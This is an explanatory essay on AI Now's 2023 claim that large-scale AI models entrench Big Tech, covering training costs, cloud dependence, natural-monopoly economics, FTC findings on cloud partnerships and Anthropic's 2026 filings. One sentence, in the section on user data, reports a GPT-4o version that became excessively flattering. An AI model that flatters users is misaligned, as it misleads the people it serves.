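# AI Now's argument that large-scale AI models entrench Big Tech power

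## What AI Now argued in April 2023

The AI Now Institute is a US policy research group that studies the social effects of artificial intelligence and the industry behind it. In April 2023 it argued that large AI models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, strengthen the biggest technology companies, because making and running them takes computing power, data and cloud services that few other organisations have. The argument is one section of *AI Now 2023 Landscape*, which Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West (2023) wrote as a strategy for confronting "tech power", so the section is advocacy as well as analysis and ends with demands for tighter regulation.

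The AI Now Institute says it started in 2017, has operated independently since mid-2022, and is funded by foundations, with no money from companies. In November 2021, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that enforces competition and consumer protection law, named both authors as advisers on AI, along with Meredith Whittaker, then AI Now's faculty director. OpenAI released ChatGPT during their last month at the agency. In January 2023, news broke that Microsoft would invest $10 billion in OpenAI, and in March OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4. AI Now published the report on April 11.

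In the report, AI Now uses "Big Tech" as shorthand for Google, Apple, Facebook (now Meta), Amazon and Microsoft. It uses "large-scale AI models" for what many researchers call "foundation models" and European Union lawmakers call "general-purpose AI". Stanford University coined the term "foundation models", which AI Now considers promotional.

### Training, running and renting

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that determine which words it produces for a given input. To train the model, software feeds it an enormous body of text, compares its prediction of each next word with the actual word, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Training the largest models takes thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months. Running the finished model, called inference, takes little computation per answer, but the total cost grows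 with every question users type. Vipra and Myers West (2023) point out in *Computational Power and AI*, a primer AI Now published that September, that inference can cost more than training over hundreds of millions of answers.

Both activities require compute, meaning chips and the data-centre capacity around them. In 2023 a server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, then the standard for training large models, cost roughly $300,000 to $400,000, and buyers faced a long waiting list. Few companies can buy thousands of these servers, so most rent capacity in data centres owned by cloud providers, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A company that doesn't want to train a model can instead pay to send its users' questions to a model on someone else's servers through an application programming interface (API).

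### The argument in five premises

The AI Now Institute made its case in continuous prose. It breaks down as follows:

1. The leading models need computing power and data on a scale that only the richest companies can afford to sustain.
2. For that reason Big Tech companies, and the companies they fund, have built most of these models.
3. Many of the models reach customers through cloud services, a market that Amazon, Microsoft and Google already dominate.
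4. Even if costs fall, Big Tech keeps a first-mover advantage, because it has had time to refine its models and build up expertise.
5. "Open" releases do not remove the dependence. Many of them share only access to a model, and projects that publish their code still need vast amounts of compute.

The institute concluded from these points that widely releasing large-scale AI models raises Big Tech's revenues and makes its position harder to challenge.

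### How much the cost figures prove

The institute gave two figures for the first premise. It said that ChatGPT cost $3 million a month to run, and that the computing to train PaLM, a language model Google announced in 2022, cost $20 million. The ChatGPT figure comes from a tweet of December 6, 2022 by Tom Goldstein, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, who estimated the cost at $100,000 a day and called this a back-of-the-envelope calculation. He assumed that the machines were always busy and took one request at a time. He added that OpenAI probably grouped requests in busy hours, which makes each one cheaper, and left chips idle in quiet hours, which wastes money. *The Inference Cost of Search Disruption*, by SemiAnalysis, put the cost about seven times higher, at $694,444 a day, or nearly $21 million a month. That estimate assumed that OpenAI needed some 3,617 servers holding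 28,936 chips.

The PaLM figure comes from an estimate that Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI and compute, published in April 2022. Heim priced the final training run at commercial cloud rates. Google's actual cost was probably lower, because it owns its chips and does not pay a rental margin. But developers also use compute for trial and error before the final run, which is why Vipra and Myers West put GPT-4's final run at around $50 million and its total cost at probably more than $100 million.

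Neither number shows that only Big Tech companies can pay. Three million dollars a month is $36 million a year, and start-ups were raising much more than that. CoreWeave, which had switched from mining cryptocurrency to renting out chips, raised $221 million from investors in April 2023 and borrowed $2.3 billion against its Nvidia hardware that summer. Both sums appear in the institute's primer.

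The growth of training costs supports AI Now's premise better than their level does. The institute also cited Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023), which covers 124 systems published between 2009 and 2022. It estimates that the cost of the final training run grew about tenfold every two years, though the true cost of these systems could be several times larger or smaller than the estimates. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) later found slower growth for the most compute-intensive models, by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016 (90 percent confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9). Even at that rate, costs rise about eightyfold in five years. A start-up that can pay for one leading model may therefore be unable to pay for the next, so the premise is most plausible as a claim about keeping up with the leading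 models. Vipra and Myers West similarly argue that anyone who wants to compete in large-scale models must end up building bigger ones than the current best.

Chatbots are also expensive to run. Will Oremus (2023), in *AI chatbots lose money every time you use them*, a June Washington Post article, described companies losing money on every chat and holding back their best models because of the expense. He also wrote that cost and the shortage of chips limited which companies could run a chatbot at all.

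### Builders, clouds and open releases

The AI Now Institute supported the second premise by naming the companies it credited with most existing large models: Google (with its Google Brain and DeepMind units), Meta, and "Microsoft (and its investee OpenAI)". It didn't count the models or specify what made a model large enough to include.

It gave no market shares for the cloud either, but the later primer explains how small companies come to rely on Big Tech. According to Vipra and Myers West, a small company that builds its own models must get compute credits from a Big Tech firm or sign some other contract with one. A company that doesn't build its own can buy from a service such as OpenAI, which had a partnership with Microsoft, or Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models that had one with Amazon. Google boasted that 70 percent of generative AI start-ups used its cloud, which Vipra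 and Myers West say to take "with a grain of salt". The figure also doesn't show that those start-ups depend on Google, since a start-up may rent from several providers and move between them.

One detail in the primer counts against the argument that large-scale AI entrenches Big Tech. According to some observers, Nvidia was sending its largest allocations of H100s to smaller cloud companies and limiting supplies to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which were designing rival chips. If they were right, the most powerful supplier in the chain had a reason to strengthen the big cloud companies' competitors.

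On the fourth premise, the institute cited a Financial Times article, *Falling costs of AI may leave its power in hands of a small group*, in which Waters (2023) argued that plunging prices would make it harder for start-ups to challenge the most prominent companies. That may be so, but a head start protects whichever company has it, and that company need not be an old incumbent. Google had PaLM by April 2022, yet OpenAI, founded in December 2015, released its chatbot to the public first.

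The institute's fifth premise was a response to a lobbying campaign. In September 2022 ten industry associations, led by the software trade group BSA, opposed legal liability for developers of general-purpose models, partly because they said it would harm open-source development in Europe. The institute replied that the industry was conflating two meanings of "open". Open source concerns licences and permissions, whereas an API lets customers use a model while its owner keeps the model and the training data. OpenAI's paper announcing GPT-4 left out even the model's size and the compute used. The institute then made the stronger claim that even projects that publish their code would probably still depend on commercial providers. It supported this claim with an essay rather than data. In *Preempting a Generative AI Monopoly* (2023), Diane Coyle, a professor of public policy at Cambridge, warned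 against leaving the technology in the hands of a few dominant companies.

AI Now's argument does not address how downloadable parameters affect the need for a Big Tech supplier. Developers can also release a model's trained parameters, and anyone who downloads them gets the result of the training without paying for it and needs compute only to run the model. The parameters of Meta's LLaMA model had leaked in March 2023. The institute cited an article about the leak, but only in connection with possible misuse.

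### Data and geopolitics

The first premise includes data alongside compute, but both of the institute's figures are for compute. The section mostly discusses training data as a source of bias and something developers should document. The AI Now Institute discusses data as a competitive advantage in the report's executive summary instead, where it lists three advantages of Big Tech.

AI Now argued that companies with the widest and deepest records of people's behaviour, collected through surveillance, will have a data advantage in consumer AI products. Technology companies have also bought other companies to extend this advantage. The argument is plausible for products such as assistants and search, but it fits the training of language models less well. OpenAI could train GPT-3, the predecessor of the models in ChatGPT, without records of people's shopping or location because it used books,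 Wikipedia, a filtered crawl of the public web and pages linked from the discussion site Reddit.

On computing power, AI Now adds that large operators run chips more efficiently and that few engineers have the skills to do this. Only a handful of companies own such infrastructure, so the institute describes AI start-ups as "barnacles on the hull of Big Tech" because they license servers from the large companies and compete to be bought by one of them. As an example of the power this gives large companies, it cites Microsoft's threat to cut off Bing search data to customers who were developing potential competitors to GPT-4. The example is a good one, but the institute lists it under computing power even though Microsoft's leverage was data.

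The third advantage is geopolitical. Talk of an AI race between the United States and China casts AI companies as strategic assets that government should support and never restrain, and it equates Big Tech's dominance with American economic strength. This claim is about politics, so it could hold even if training were cheap. Such talk would also help any large American developer, including a new one.

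### "Pathologies of scale"

The AI Now Institute listed market power among the "pathologies of scale", along with discrimination, weaknesses in privacy and security, and environmental damage. It argued that all of these come from the size of the models. To support this, it devoted a box in the section to *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper in which Bender, Gebru and colleagues asked whether language models can be too big.

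"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argues that larger models require more money and energy. It cites an estimate that improving machine translation by 0.1 on BLEU, a standard quality score, took $150,000 of extra compute. Such costs, it says, "erect barriers to entry", limiting who can do the research and which languages benefit. It also argues that training sets scraped from the web over-represent dominant views and grow too large for anyone to document afterwards. It describes a language model as stitching together word sequences according to how they combine in its training data, "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". It warns that chasing benchmark scores with ever larger models could draw effort away from cheaper and better directions.

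The remark about barriers to entry matters most for the entrenchment argument, together with the idea that researchers and companies choose scale, which AI Now developed later. Vipra and Myers West argue that cloud providers have strong incentives to keep the field committed to large models because they have spent heavily on hardware. *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI* (2024) describes a similar pressure inside universities, where reviewers ask for large-scale experiments that most labs can't afford, so the labs turn to industry for compute.

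The institute's argument also draws on the paper's history. Tech Brew's *Inside a Hot-Button Research Paper* (2021) reports that Timnit Gebru, co-lead of Google's Ethical AI team, tweeted on December 2, 2020, that Google had fired her after a dispute over the paper. The institute wrote that Google also forced out Margaret Mitchell, her co-lead and co-author. The episode concerns a company's power over its own researchers, not its market power.

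The other pathologies lend little support to the claim that large-scale models entrench Big Tech's power. If a public university trained a model of the same size on the same web text, the model would have much the same biases, and training it with the same electricity and hardware would produce the same emissions. These harms may be good reasons to regulate large models whoever owns them.

The institute also doubted that the models were a real scientific advance, citing the many prompts they failed to answer meaningfully. Those doubts are now outdated given later AI results, but the entrenchment claim does not depend on them, because more capable models make control of the compute behind them more valuable.

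### Concentration, incumbency and dependence

"Entrench Big Tech power" can mean that few companies build the leading models (concentration), that those companies are the old giants (incumbency), or that everyone else relies on the giants' infrastructure (dependence). These don't always occur together. If three new companies built all the leading models in their own data centres, there would be concentration without incumbency or dependence. There would be dependence but very little concentration if a hundred companies built good models and all of them rented computing power from Microsoft.

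High costs directly support only the claim about concentration. They imply that few companies will build large-scale models, but not which ones. In the extreme case, they might produce a natural monopoly, a market that one company can supply more cheaply than two or more could. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI research* supports only the same claim. It describes costs that keep out start-ups and poorly funded universities while a small number of private companies come to dominate the field, but those companies could include a young one with enough investors. The claim about incumbency needs the second and fourth premises, and the claim about dependence needs the third and fifth. AI Now later made dependence the central claim of *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose*, which presents the owners of cloud infrastructure as the companies best placed to win.

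The AI Now Institute listed OpenAI as Microsoft's investee, which let it count the most prominent model of the day as a Big Tech product and treat concentration and incumbency as one claim. If OpenAI is counted as a separate company, it still supports the claim of concentration, since it was one of very few developers at that level. It also supports the claim of dependence, since Vipra and Myers West trace both its change from a nonprofit to a for-profit partnership and Microsoft's $10 billion investment to its need for compute. But it becomes the main counterexample to the claim of incumbency, because it was a newcomer that had got ahead of Google. Which classification is right depends on how much control Microsoft gained through its investment, and the institute did not examine the terms of the deal.

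## Whether high training costs lead to monopoly in theory

The AI Now Institute argued that high costs entrench large companies, but it did not provide an economic model of how they would do so. Economists and legal scholars have examined how this might happen, and they disagree about how many companies the market for foundation models can support.

### When one company is cheapest

Economists call a market a natural monopoly when one company can supply all of it at a lower total cost than two companies could. If C(q) is the total cost of producing a quantity q, and Q is the size of the market, this means that C(Q) is less than C(q1) + C(q2) for any positive q1 and q2 that add up to Q.

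Foundation models seem to fit this definition because a company pays for training once, however much it sells. If training costs F and serving each unit of output costs c, a company that sells q units spends F + cq in total, or F/q + c per unit. Two companies that split the market each pay F, so together they spend F more than a single company would.

The numbers in this example are invented. Training a model costs $1 billion, and the model lasts a year. A unit, say a large batch of answers, costs $2 to serve. Customers buy 10 billion units a year, and the companies share the market equally.

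| Companies | Units sold by each | Total cost of supplying the market | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 billion | $21 billion | $2.10 |
| 2 | 5 billion | $22 billion | $2.20 |
| 5 | 2 billion | $25 billion | $2.50 |
| 10 | 1 billion | $30 billion | $3.00 |

A company with a tenth of the market loses money at any price below $3, while a company with half of it makes a profit at $2.50. The larger company can cut its price, take the smaller one's customers and lower its own cost per unit further. Companies of equal size can also drive each other into losses, because once they have trained their models, each of them gains from any extra sale above $2. If customers regard the models as interchangeable, the companies undercut each other until the price is close to $2, which economists call Bertrand competition. None of them then recovers the billion dollars it spent on training, and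 those that can't sustain the losses leave the market.

Several companies can survive if each can charge more than its serving cost, for instance because some customers prefer its model. With a margin of m per unit, the companies together earn mQ to pay for training, which is enough to support mQ/F of them. At a price of $2.50 the margin is 50 cents, so the market in the example supports five companies, even though a single company could supply the whole market more cheaply. The market would support ten if demand doubled, but only one if training cost $5 billion.

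High serving costs help small sellers, because they make training a smaller part of the price. In the example, a company with a fifth of the market has costs per unit 19 percent above a monopolist's. If serving a unit cost 10 cents instead of $2, the company's costs per unit would be three times the monopolist's. When models go out of date quickly, every company has to pay F again, which favours large sellers, but the leader's old model also gives it little protection against an entrant with a better one.

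### The tendency to monopoly at the frontier

Five months after AI Now's report, Vipra and Korinek (2023) argued in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* that the market for the most capable ("frontier") models tends towards natural monopoly. Jai Vipra also co-wrote AI Now's primer on computing power. The Brookings Institution, which published the paper, receives money from Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon.

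Vipra and Korinek add economies of scope to the economies of scale in the example. One company can adapt a single model both to plan holidays and to find errors in code, which is cheaper than two companies each building their own. Vipra and Korinek note that a single producer would be most efficient, because training several large models for the same tasks duplicates the cost, but would also have substantial market power.

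They also argue that the inputs are scarce. Big Tech companies hold emails, searches and videos that others can't collect from the public web. Most engineers who can build the best models work for the companies that already have such models, so an entrant must pay extra to hire them. Microsoft reportedly spent $1.2 billion on a supercomputer for OpenAI. Vipra and Korinek thought that even such sums would not keep entrants from matching existing models for long, and that the serious barrier was to building larger ones. Companies behind the frontier can use cheaper chips and find capable engineers more easily. Vipra and Korinek therefore expected a few dominant companies at the frontier and intense competition behind it.

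They were more cautious than AI Now about the value of a head start. They expected a first mover to keep its advantage only by spending heavily on products, marketing and distribution.

*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024), a revised version, reported that 16 labs had passed the original GPT-4 by November 2024 and that pricing looked close to Bertrand competition. In September 2023, GPT-4 had been well ahead of its rivals. Korinek and Vipra kept their analysis of costs but now wrote only that economies of scale and scope "may create a tendency" towards concentration. Rising training costs reduce the number of companies that a market of a given size can support, while growing demand increases it, and they considered it unclear whether costs or demand would grow faster. They also described an "intelligence feedback loop", in which the lab with the best model uses it to develop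 the next one faster and so extends its lead.

### The case against natural monopoly

In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib reject the idea that general-purpose AI models are a natural monopoly. They respond to arguments based on fixed costs, user data and current market concentration.

Goldstein and Salib argue that the cost of training a model matters only relative to the market it opens up. They compare a speculative $1 billion for training GPT-5 with perhaps $5 billion for serving ChatGPT's users and more than $10 billion in revenue. This comparison leaves out most research spending. They acknowledge that the leading companies lose money and attribute the losses mainly to investment in research and growth. But if a company must repeat its research spending every year to stay at the frontier, that spending is a fixed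 cost, and total fixed costs are much larger than the cost of one training run.

Goldstein and Salib's better argument is that following the leader is cheap. They cite an estimate by Epoch AI researchers that improved methods halve training costs every eight months, which would let a company two years behind pay an eighth of the original price. Performance also follows a power law, in which each further improvement requires a multiple of the previous compute, so a company with far less compute ends up only slightly behind. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model for just over $5 million, and V3 outperformed GPT-4, which had cost more than $100 million. The $5 million excludes the research behind the method, but Goldstein and Salib reply that anyone can now repeat the method. They say railways would not have been much of a natural monopoly if the cost of laying track had halved every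 eight months in the nineteenth century.

Reaching a fixed level of capability gets cheaper over time, even as reaching the highest level gets more expensive. Cottier and colleagues found that leading training runs cost 2.4 times more each year. Customers who are content with a slightly older model can therefore buy from cheaper followers. For tasks that only the newest models can do, the leaders can still charge high prices until the followers catch up. Goldstein and Salib accept this but expect the followers to catch up quickly.

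User data could lead to monopoly if a popular model collects more data, which improves the model and attracts more users, until a small lead becomes impossible to overcome. Whether that happens depends on how quickly extra data becomes less useful. Korinek and Vipra cite a result by the economist Joshua Gans that a lagging company can come out ahead if the returns from extra data fall fast enough. Goldstein and Salib think these returns do fall, and that beyond some point more user data makes a model worse. Their example is a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that became excessively flattering, which they attribute to too much training on users' preferences.

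They add that user data is no longer central to progress. Companies now improve models mainly through reinforcement learning. A model makes many attempts at a problem with a checkable answer, such as one in mathematics, and training strengthens the reasoning that led to correct answers. This requires good problems and well-built virtual environments. User data could matter again if, say, a model had to learn an electrician's work by directing people on real jobs. Korinek and Vipra also regard user data as a secondary source of improvement.

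Goldstein and Salib accept that only a few companies build the best models, but they think these companies compete fiercely. The lead has passed between OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Elon Musk's xAI and Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude. OpenAI charged $10 for a million tokens (word fragments) of input to its o3 model and $1.25 for the more capable GPT-5. Customers also have different tastes. Some prefer Claude's manner or its code, and in the worked example such preferences keep the margin above zero.

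The history Goldstein and Salib recount is a problem for AI Now's argument. In 2017 Google had the money and the data centres, and its researchers had just invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. OpenAI and Anthropic overtook it anyway. Goldstein and Salib play down Big Tech's investments in both companies, arguing that capital always comes from earlier successes and that the investors do not control the start-ups outright. However, they leave out vertical integration and take no position on the future of the chip and cloud markets, which they concede look substantially more concentrated than the market for models. AI Now's claim about dependence is largely about those markets, so Goldstein and Salib do not answer it.

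### Facts and definitions

Vipra and Korinek's factual disagreement with Goldstein and Salib is about how long a lead lasts. In 2023, Vipra and Korinek expected scarce compute and talent to keep most companies away from the frontier. Goldstein and Salib, writing after DeepSeek's success, expect followers to keep catching up at low cost indefinitely. DeepSeek's V3 does not settle the matter, because it was slightly behind OpenAI's best model when it appeared, and Vipra and Korinek had predicted strong competition just behind the frontier.

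The remaining differences are largely a matter of definition. Vipra and Korinek apply "natural monopoly" to the most capable models, while Goldstein and Salib apply it to all general-purpose models together. Goldstein and Salib start from the cost inequality but then argue that the deciding factor is the ratio of fixed costs to demand. In the worked example, that ratio determines how many companies survive and how much money they waste on duplicate training. It has no effect on the inequality, which holds for any F above zero.

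One of their arguments could show that the inequality doesn't hold. They imagine a ping-pong ball factory at full capacity, and argue that a second company may be able to build the next factory more cheaply than the first could. This argument is weaker for AI, because a company can copy a trained model onto new servers without training it again. Vipra and Korinek therefore have the better case under the strict definition, but a market can meet that definition and still support several competitors.

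### Why incumbents might win

*Old Moats for New Models* (Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, 2025) offers a reason why incumbents in particular might win. It applies the economist David Teece's 1986 framework, in which the profits from an invention depend on how easily others can copy it and on who controls the "complementary assets", meaning whatever else a company needs to turn the invention into a product.

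They don't expect patents or secrecy to keep innovative entrants out for long. Google's researchers published the transformer design, and much AI research may be too abstract to patent. Secrecy protects the craft knowledge of experienced engineers for a while, but engineers change employers and models leak. Complementary assets, such as brands and distribution, can protect incumbents for longer. They have kept Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk dominant in the synthetic insulin market, even though patents on the formulations expired more than two decades ago.

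Azoulay and colleagues list six such assets for AI: compute, the systems that serve models to users, safety procedures, benchmarks, non-public training data, and the data that users generate. Meta, for example, planned to own 350,000 H100 chips by the end of 2024, worth about $10 billion at retail prices. Even if Meta publishes a model's parameters, it controls the machines that train the next one. Companies that own browsers or messaging apps can also make their own model the default. Azoulay and colleagues expect incumbents to confine newcomers to building applications on the incumbents' models, as happened with smartphones.

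In Teece's framework, though, an asset blocks entry only if a few companies control it and it has no good substitutes. If several cloud providers compete to rent out chips, an entrant depends more on having money than on any one provider. Any well-funded lab can develop safety procedures and benchmarks. Private data and control over browsers are harder to buy, so they support the claim about incumbency better than compute does.

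The paper also overstates serving costs. It suggests that running ChatGPT may cost more every week than training GPT-4 did, but the SemiAnalysis estimate it cites comes to about $4.9 million a week. At that rate, serving costs would take nearly five months to reach $100 million.

In *Contested Ground*, Asoni, Farronato and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic about competition. They ask whether AI shares three features that helped a few companies dominate search and social media. AI largely lacks network effects, in which each user makes a service more valuable to the others, because most people use AI tools on their own. Data feedback is weaker than in search because conversations are harder to use to improve the product automatically. And companies charge for AI, so a newcomer can undercut them. The last point is less certain because chatbots also have free versions, which Vipra and Korinek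 interpreted as selling below cost to win market share.

Asoni and colleagues also surveyed 323 people about their organisations. Of the 281 who answered the question about models, 80.4 percent reported using more than one, which suggests that a new supplier can win business without displacing an old one. But the response rate was only 0.5 percent, and the figure does not show how customers divide their spending among models. Of those who answered about cloud services, only 47.4 percent used more than one provider. Asoni and colleagues also counted about 85 companies making foundation models, but only about 30 providing compute and 20 designing chips. Their evidence of competition is therefore weakest for the infrastructure on which AI Now's argument depends.

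Three of the four authors had advised technology companies on competition cases, including Microsoft on investigations into its partnership with OpenAI. The fourth, Chiara Farronato, joined an Anthropic advisory council after the research.

Customers may also find it harder to use several suppliers in the future. *Up the Stack* argues that AI labs can make little lasting profit from selling model output, so they will probably embed themselves in their customers' businesses and deliberately make switching expensive.

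### A monopoly could belong to a newcomer

Even if one of these mechanisms did produce a monopoly, Big Tech would not necessarily own it. The intelligence feedback loop would favour whichever lab was ahead when it took hold. Azoulay and colleagues expect today's incumbents to win if the assets that matter now remain important. But they allow that the decisive assets may not have emerged yet, in which case new entrants could control the industry, including companies still to be founded.

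If OpenAI or Anthropic became the only supplier of leading models, Big Tech companies could still profit by renting it computing capacity or owning shares in it. How much power this gave them would depend on who owned the data centres and what the contracts allowed.

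## What market data and contracts show

### Costs, chips and clouds

Training a leading model now costs far more than the $20 million that AI Now quoted for PaLM in 2023. In April 2024 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimated that the models then in training cost close to $1 billion each and expected costs of $5 billion to $10 billion in 2025 and 2026, according to the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). Anthropic's later accounts make that forecast believable.

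Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. Citing the filing, Zinner (2026) reports in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* that compute and infrastructure cost 55 percent of revenue in the first half of the year, or about $9 billion. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, gives higher figures of $9.7 billion for research and development and another $2.4 billion for serving customers. The accounts differ, but both put Anthropic's spending at roughly $1.5 billion a month or more. Because this includes experiments and everyday use, it is closer to the cost of staying at the frontier, which matters more for concentration than the cost of a single model.

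Ownership of the chips is harder to measure. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and elsewhere, covers 500 large systems. Companies' share of the total computing power rose from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025, and most of that gain came out of the shares held by governments and universities. But the data set covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity, and its "companies" include newcomers such as Elon Musk's xAI, which owned the largest system, with 200,000 chips. Spending figures show the incumbents' lead more clearly. The AI Now Institute reported in 2025 that Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon expected to spend some $300 billion on data centres that year.

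Synergy Research Group estimated that Amazon had 30 percent of the world cloud market in the second quarter of 2025, Microsoft 20 percent and Google 13 percent. These shares are only a rough guide to who rents out AI compute, because they include ordinary services such as website hosting. They don't measure who owns that compute, since they leave out the chips that Google and Meta use for their own products.

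The market for closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's service or a partner's, is at least as concentrated. The newsletter Interconnects counts four substantive providers and describes the market for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, as far more crowded. AI Now's claim about concentration therefore holds best for the strongest closed models and the infrastructure they run on.

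### Who sells the strongest models

In 2025 the AI Now Institute wrote that the "bench of key players" in AI had hardly changed in two years. It listed Microsoft, Google, Meta, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic. Half of these companies are not Big Tech by the institute's own definition, and Musk announced xAI in July 2023, three months after the institute's original report. As in 2023, the institute linked OpenAI to Microsoft, and it now linked Anthropic to Amazon and Google. Without those links, the list is weak evidence that large-scale AI entrenches incumbents.

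AI Now was right that some challengers had faded. Inflection AI, one of the newcomers it recalled from 2023, made a deal with Microsoft in March 2024, and Inflection's chief executive went on to run Microsoft's AI division. FTC staff describe two similar deals, Google's with Character.AI and Amazon's with Adept, that each brought the start-up's chief executive into a senior job at the larger company.

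The surviving newcomers now have very large revenues. Anthropic's revenue was $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026, about fourteen times that of a year earlier, and $17.0 billion in the third quarter alone (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). OpenAI's annualised revenue had already passed $20 billion by the end of 2025.

The AI Now Institute called it "an unlikely prospect" that OpenAI would capitalise on ChatGPT's users, and wrote in the same report that no profitable uses of the technology were on the horizon. It was wrong about revenue, but its doubt about lasting profit is still reasonable, especially for OpenAI, which was losing money even as its sales grew. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026, then lost $567 million in the third because of $5 billion in short-term compute charges.

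Owning a great deal of compute has not guaranteed a leading model. Amazon has the largest cloud business in the world, and Anthropic is one of its customers. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that when Amazon released the parameters of its Ergo model on December 1, 2026, Ergo matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 175 days earlier. Amazon may have stronger models that it hasn't released. Google is the main incumbent that has both the infrastructure and models near the frontier.

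Geoffrey Manne and Dirk Auer made a related argument in *From Data Myths to Data Reality* (2024), concluding from ChatGPT that data is a much weaker barrier to entry than regulators had assumed. Competition authorities had long worried that the large platforms' user data would keep rivals out. Yet OpenAI, which had very little user data, released the breakthrough product ahead of Google, Meta and Amazon, which had a lot. Google has funded Manne and Auer's think tank, the International Center for Law & Economics, and their conclusion suits Google. Still, OpenAI trained GPT-3 without records of people's behaviour, which supports their conclusion.

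ChatGPT's success is much weaker evidence that compute is no barrier, because OpenAI had exclusive use of a Microsoft supercomputer, which Microsoft described in 2020 as one of the five most powerful publicly disclosed machines in the world. Private data may become more valuable now that developers have used most of the public web. FTC staff found that at least one developer had sought, or planned to seek, training data from its cloud partner's own products.

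### What the cloud partners got

The best evidence about dependence comes from the FTC's study of three partnerships. In January 2024 the agency ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic to provide information and documents, and its staff published their findings a year later. The documents cover the period up to September 2024. The staff blacked out many details and often referred to "at least one" partnership without naming it. They did not assess whether anyone had broken the law or harmed competition. Two commissioners partially dissented in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2025).

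The sums below are those that companies and journalists had made public by January 2025.

| Partnership | Investment in the developer | Developer's promised cloud spending |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, not counting any promise tied to Amazon's last $4 billion |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

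FTC staff use the term "circular spending" for deals in which a cloud provider invests in an AI developer and the developer spends much of the money on the provider's services. The provider earns cloud revenue and keeps its stake in the developer. One provider noted internally that it had little to lose, because it could resell the machines or use them itself if the developer ran out of money. Another company said publicly that separate teams negotiated the investment and the cloud contract, but internal documents suggest that several companies saw the two as linked.

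The stakes gave the providers a share of the gains without ordinary control. Amazon and Google reportedly held non-voting shares in Anthropic. Microsoft reportedly had a right to up to $92 billion of OpenAI's profits, and according to AI Now, Microsoft also received 20 percent of OpenAI's revenue. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until July 2024. At least one provider had a right to advance notice of its partner's important decisions.

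Some terms restricted how developers could sell their models. At least one contract effectively required the developer to keep the models on its partner's cloud as good as those it sold directly. The developer could not release a new model through its own service first, or offer a better version there to attract customers.

Several providers could also test or commercialise their partners' core technology, and one planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs. At least one described its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model was competitive. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft would have "all of the rights to continue the innovation". One provider saw weekly revenue trends at a developer whose products it might later compete with. This evidence supports AI Now's argument most strongly, because a provider that can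 learn its partner's business is in a better position than one that only earns revenue from it.

But the developers had bargaining power too. They got discounts on computing that were sometimes much larger than the advertised ones. One provider complained that a few large customers used a disproportionate share of its scarce chips at steep discounts. Another wanted its partnership partly so that a major developer wouldn't train only on a competitor's chips. Smaller companies outside these deals had no such leverage, and may therefore be the most dependent on the providers. In 2023 one provider wrote that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed chips for short periods and couldn't sign long contracts.

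*Big AI* (2024), by Fernando van der Vlist, Anne Helmond and Fabian Ferrari, examines the cloud platforms of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. These platforms offer hardware, ready-made models, development tools and marketplaces for finished applications, so a hospital or a bank can come to depend on them without training a model. The study maps these offerings but can't establish how costly leaving would be for those customers.

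### Looser exclusivity, larger bills

Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in 2019, and the companies reaffirmed this in 2023. They loosened the arrangement in January 2025, when OpenAI announced a large data-centre project with Oracle and others. The AI Now Institute described the new relationship as one of mutual dependence. Microsoft kept its share of revenue, its access to OpenAI's technology and the exclusive right to offer OpenAI's API on its cloud. In October 2025 the companies renegotiated again. Microsoft took a stake of about 27 percent in OpenAI's new for-profit company and gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's computing contracts, which left OpenAI freer to buy from other providers. OpenAI also promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

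Anthropic did the same with more suppliers. Its amended filing of November 2, 2026, disclosed $895.4 billion in commitments, almost all for compute and infrastructure. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists the largest cloud contracts: at least $121.3 billion for Google, $110.0 billion for Amazon and $44.9 billion for Microsoft. Anthropic owes these sums whether or not it uses the capacity. In the FTC's figures for 2024, its commitments to Amazon and Google totaled at least $7 billion.

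Anthropic is less firmly committed than the headline total suggests. According to AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026), an investor's summary, about $213.8 billion of the total depends on conditions or comes with a right to terminate, and $69.8 billion falls due within a year. Anthropic can cover that first year's payments with the $131 billion that Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) says it has on hand.

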